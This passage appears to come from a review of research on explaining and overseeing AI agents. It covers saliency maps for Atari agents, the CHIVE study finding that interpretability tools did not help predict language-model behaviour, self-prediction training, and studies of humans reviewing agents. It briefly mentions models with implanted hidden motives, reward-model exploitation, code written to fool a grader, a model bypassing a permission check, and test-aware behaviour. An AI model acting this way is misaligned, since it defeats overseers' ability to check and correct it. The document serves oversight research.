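The saliency maps correctly showed which pixels affected the output. The mistakes came from translating those pixels into ideas such as "aiming at the tunnel". Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by changing the game.

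*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) later compared five methods on four games. It tested whether the maps depended on what the agent had learned, and whether degrading the highlighted parts of the input affected the agent's decisions. These tests can rule out a bad map, but people can still infer the wrong concept from a map that passes them.

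### Thousands of small experiments on language models

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues set up a similar test for language models in *Would this change your answer?* Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and searches for prompt changes that stop it.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than "max", then adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, and with "upper" and "lower" it appeared in about 57%. Showing the function without the surrounding program made little difference. The names apparently misled the model about what the code did.

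CHIVE finds and investigates such cases in four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. About 91% of the prompts come from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest include system prompts or tools.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single answer.
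3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the cases with high scores.

The explanations may still be partly wrong, so the researchers used only the measured results to test the interpretability tools. They turned each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so small changes could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were still plausible, because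 the investigating agent had thought each of those edits worth trying.

Claude Opus 4.8 then acted as the predictor. It read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. A call to either autoencoder could cover 32 tokens. The predictor could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment or something close to it.

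The researchers repeated the test with predictors from two other companies. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

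No tool helped any predictor, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. For Opus, the researchers tried 2, 5 and 10 calls, and 16, 32 and 64 tokens per call. The differences from reading the conversation alone ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and none was distinguishable from zero. The tools also did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, even when it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

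### The missing link between cause and behaviour

Each tool changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16% of claims, sometimes for good reason. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimizing it. The code was an artefact of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a compiled program. The predictor first assumed that the surrounding decompiler output had caused the error. But the autoencoder's descriptions were all about compiler optimization and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorized the association. The predictor raised its probability that the error would persist without the surrounding output from 0.25 to 0.72, and the error did persist.

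In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that the default setting did not matter. But changing the setting stopped Gemma from looking up xqc. The predictor had leaned towards the right answer before it used the autoencoder.

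With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, so its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the problem to the descriptions, which usually covered both the feature of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never connected the two. For 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions the predictor had requested stated the causal link in only three cases. Even when the researchers searched the descriptions of every token, they found the link in only 1.2% of cases, so choosing the wrong tokens was not the main problem.

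Vaguer clues were more common. A language model found at least one in 47% of the cases where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't. But adding the clues to predictions based on the conversation improved the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly duplicated information already in the conversation.

This may explain why the same kinds of tools have done well in audits of models with implanted motives, such as the one trained to exploit reward models. When researchers train a model to hide a secret, the secret shows up in its activations even though the prompt never mentions it, so an unexpected topic is a strong clue. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as a name or the order of a list, so a description that mentions it doesn't stand out from descriptions of the rest of the prompt.

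Written reasoning can also leave out the cause of a choice. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, but in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

### How far the negative result reaches

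The researchers had helped to develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to want this result. The blog version of *Would this change your answer?* gives two reasons why the tools might still be useful in real investigations. First, most of the behaviours in the test were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and a model that writes code to fool its grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. Second, auditors often ask what a model believed, for example whether it knew that it was hiding something, and the answer can be worth knowing for its own sake.

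Many claims about a model's beliefs imply a prediction about its behaviour. The researchers cite a model that bypassed a permission check and, according to the readings, considered this legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it considered this illegitimate, and the readings provide little evidence about that. The researchers now regard causal claims based on such tools as "suggestive evidence". They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript.

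*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a repost of the same piece, includes a further defence of the tools by one of the researchers, who argues that CHIVE can only include behaviour that changes when somebody edits the prompt. This favours methods that work from inputs and outputs, and the tools may be more useful when no suitable edit exists. For example, a model may have refrained from serious harm because it recognized a test, but testing this with an edit would require a realistic scenario in which the model could kill somebody, which is very hard to build. A model might also give an answer with a flaw that it recognizes and people can't detect. The defence is reasonable, but it implies that the tools are most useful in cases where there is no easy way to check them.

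Another common defence is that researchers can use the tools to find possible explanations, then test them by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this with four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the replies in Russian and the calculator that returned 492. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. Both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts at each case. The people writing the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the hard part in these cases was apparently choosing between plausible causes, which the tools had not helped with in the main test.

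The test also excluded steering and activation patching, so it doesn't count against the experiments in earlier sections that changed a network's activations and observed a different action. Nobody knows how high a perfect reader of activations could have scored, because some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own past answers and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed them. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had carried out its own investigations, so it wasn't learning from a stronger model's experiments.

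Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in cases they had not seen. Their AUROC scores were within 0.03 of those of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. Training also helped with planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, users described a personal conflict and said who they thought was at fault. The researchers asked the model whether it would have given a different verdict without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it had not. With hints in exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still often said a hint had changed its answer when it had not. The larger model had the opposite problem and rarely said yes, even after training.

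This skill might come from access to the model's own internal state or from learning how the model tends to behave. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical questions about Qwen, then did the same with questions about Llama. A model with access to its own internal state should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither had this advantage. Earlier studies with planted hints had produced mixed results, and the researchers suggest that an advantage might appear with more training data.

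Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits. But they were specific, confidently worded and often wrong, so they misled stronger models, which predicted better without them.

### People watching agents

So far the predictors have been language models, but people also need to use these readings. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017) studied what people look for when they can control a replay. Ten pairs of experienced players watched a 16-minute game of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. They could pause, rewind, change the speed and inspect any part of the map. The researchers told them that one of the two competitors was an AI, although both were human professionals.

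More than 70% of the participants' questions were about what was happening, and only 10% were about why a player had or had not done something. So much happened at once that the participants missed events they considered important and decided not to follow up others. Rewinding a run doesn't help much if the observer doesn't know which moment to return to.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations in a much simpler game. At each of 14 decisions, an agent had to attack something in one of four areas. The 124 participants had no background in AI, and all of them saw the game and the score. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth also saw both the maps and the bars.

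Reward bars split the agent's estimate of future reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. With Q for the estimated value of an action and one term for each of the six types:

Q(state, action) = Q₁(state, action) + Q₂(state, action) + … + Q₆(state, action)

If one attack is worth 100 for destroying an enemy and −40 for harming friends, its total is 60. Another attack worth 70 with no harm to friends would be better, and the bars show that the first attack scores lower because it harms friends.

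At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Seeing reward bars had a significant effect overall (p = 0.012), but seeing saliency maps did not (p = 0.086). Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking enemies. The agent did have this fault, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training.

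Participants also predicted each decision before seeing what the agent did and why. Explanations of earlier decisions did not consistently improve these predictions, even though they helped people give a better account of the agent, and no group improved over the session. When the agent did something counterintuitive, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some participants tried to take everything into account, while those without explanations used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

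*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) kept the explanation the same and changed how people worked through it. AAR stands for after-action review, a method the US Army developed for discussing training exercises. The 65 participants knew strategy games but had not studied AI. They watched a speeded-up replay of an agent losing a game. The replay paused at two decisions, and participants could then examine part of the agent's search tree, which showed the future states it had predicted and its estimated chances of winning. The tree contained ten faults, such as a damaged base regaining health, which the rules don't allow. The faults had arisen naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some to make them easier to spot.

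About half the participants explored the tree as they liked. The others followed the review process, working through the tree one row at a time and writing down what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They could also label the problems they found.

| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
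| Share of reports that identified a fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review group was also more accurate, although reporting more problems usually means more false alarms. Its members spent longer on the task, so extra time and effort may partly explain the benefit. Even with the review, participants missed more than three quarters of the faults. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues had earlier found that people could use explanations of this type to show that an agent's predictions were false. This is easier than judging whether a saliency map makes sense, because a predicted state can break the rules of the game.

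For language model agents, the usual explanation is a list of the agent's steps with its stated reasons. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once, and could watch the browser, read the agent's steps and intervene. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. On another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

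In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

The researchers then designed a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Hutter and Pradel's debugger likewise made little difference to how well people understood what a coding agent had done. More worryingly, when participants missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer with the new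 interface, by 0.85 standard deviations.
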